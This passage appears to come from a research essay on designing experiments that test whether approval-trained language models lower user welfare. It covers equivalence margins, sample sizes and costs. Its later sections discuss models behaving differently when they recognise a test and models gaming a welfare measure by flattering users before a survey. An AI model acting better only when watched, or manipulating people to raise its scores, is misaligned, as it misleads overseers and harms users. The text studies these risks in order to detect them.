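A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model is safe. Suppose the approval-trained model lowers the rate of better choices by 1 percentage point. If the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point fall to a 2-point rise, a large effect is unlikely, but if the range runs from a 9-point fall to a 7-point rise, the effect could still be large in either direction.

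Researchers can deal with this by setting an equivalence margin beforehand, which is the largest effect they would be willing to call negligible. With a margin of 5 points, they would call the effect negligible only if the whole 90% confidence interval lay between −5 and +5. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

people in each group. At a rate of 64%, that is about 1,600 people for a 5-point margin and 4,400 for a 3-point margin. Ruling out a moderate effect therefore takes far more people than detecting a large one.

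The margin should depend on how much harm the effect would do. In the five-day trial, the researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations. A sample that size could easily miss the fall in social satisfaction seen in the three-week trial, which was only 0.20.

The average effect can also fall within a margin when the harm is concentrated in a few users. The model that moves 2% of users by 50 points would meet either margin above. The plan therefore needs a second margin for the people most likely to be targets, and researchers shouldn't call the model's effect negligible unless it meets both.

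### Is the test too expensive?

Greubel and colleagues paid participants an average of £4.46. At that rate, paying 220 people for a one-session experiment would cost about £1,000, not counting recruitment fees or larger stakes. Paying even 32,600 people would cost only about £145,000.

The three-week part costs more per person. Detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations takes about 390 people in each group. The five-day trial paid $20 an hour for sessions that averaged 26 minutes. At that rate, twelve sessions would cost about $104 a person, or $83,000 for 800 people. Researchers can save money by running matched profiles first, then the fund and ticket tasks, and starting the long trial only after they have settled on the welfare questions. Some harms may appear only with repeated use, so researchers should still run the long trial even if the short tasks find nothing.

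These sums are modest for a large AI company but a serious expense for a university team. Access is a greater obstacle for outsiders, because developers rarely offer the checkpoint from before approval training. Academics can train small open models themselves, as Wen and colleagues did, but the results may not hold for the models most people use.

### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that can detect that it is in an experiment may behave differently there. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability in leading models, notes that a model might behave well because it is being checked, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal activity.

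An experiment with real participants asking real questions gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested than a benchmark with simulated users does. But a choice between two invented funds may still look like a test. The approval-trained checkpoint may also be better at recognising tests than the earlier one, which would account for part of the difference in their behaviour.

One way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read what it writes. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a scoring guide for remarks such as "this might be a test". This method misses models that recognise the test without mentioning it, and a remark doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models changed their behaviour little when they said they were being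 tested.

A stronger check is to randomise the clues. For half the participants, the model's instructions would include a note that the conversation is part of a study. If the gap between checkpoints shrinks when the note is present, the approval-trained model behaves better when told it is being tested, and the result without the note may also understate how much it steers ordinary users. If the note makes no difference, either the model doesn't adapt to tests or it had already detected the experiment, and behaviour alone can't show which. A developer could look for further evidence by running the fund and ticket tasks inside its normal product, with users who have agreed to take part in occasional experiments.

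### What if welfare becomes the next target?

A developer that finds approval rising and welfare falling will be tempted to add the welfare survey to the training signal. The model could then raise its score by giving better advice or by convincing people that their lives are going well, perhaps just by praising their progress shortly before the survey. Similarly, the safety examples that Williams and colleagues mixed into training improved benchmark scores more than behaviour.

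This is a reason to keep some measures out of training, though developers can still train for welfare. The developer could train on one set of survey questions while an outside group keeps another set, along with new versions of the fund and ticket tasks. The ticket task helps because a model can more easily persuade someone to feel satisfied than make them believe they have a ticket when they don't. The outside group would also need to change its tasks regularly, because a model could learn to handle one familiar fund choice honestly and still flatter people about everything else.

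A slow and imperfect welfare survey may be a better training signal than a thumbs-up. The developer can check by comparing the survey results with measures it didn't use in training. If both improve, the training has probably helped people. If only the survey results improve, the model has probably learned to influence how people answer.
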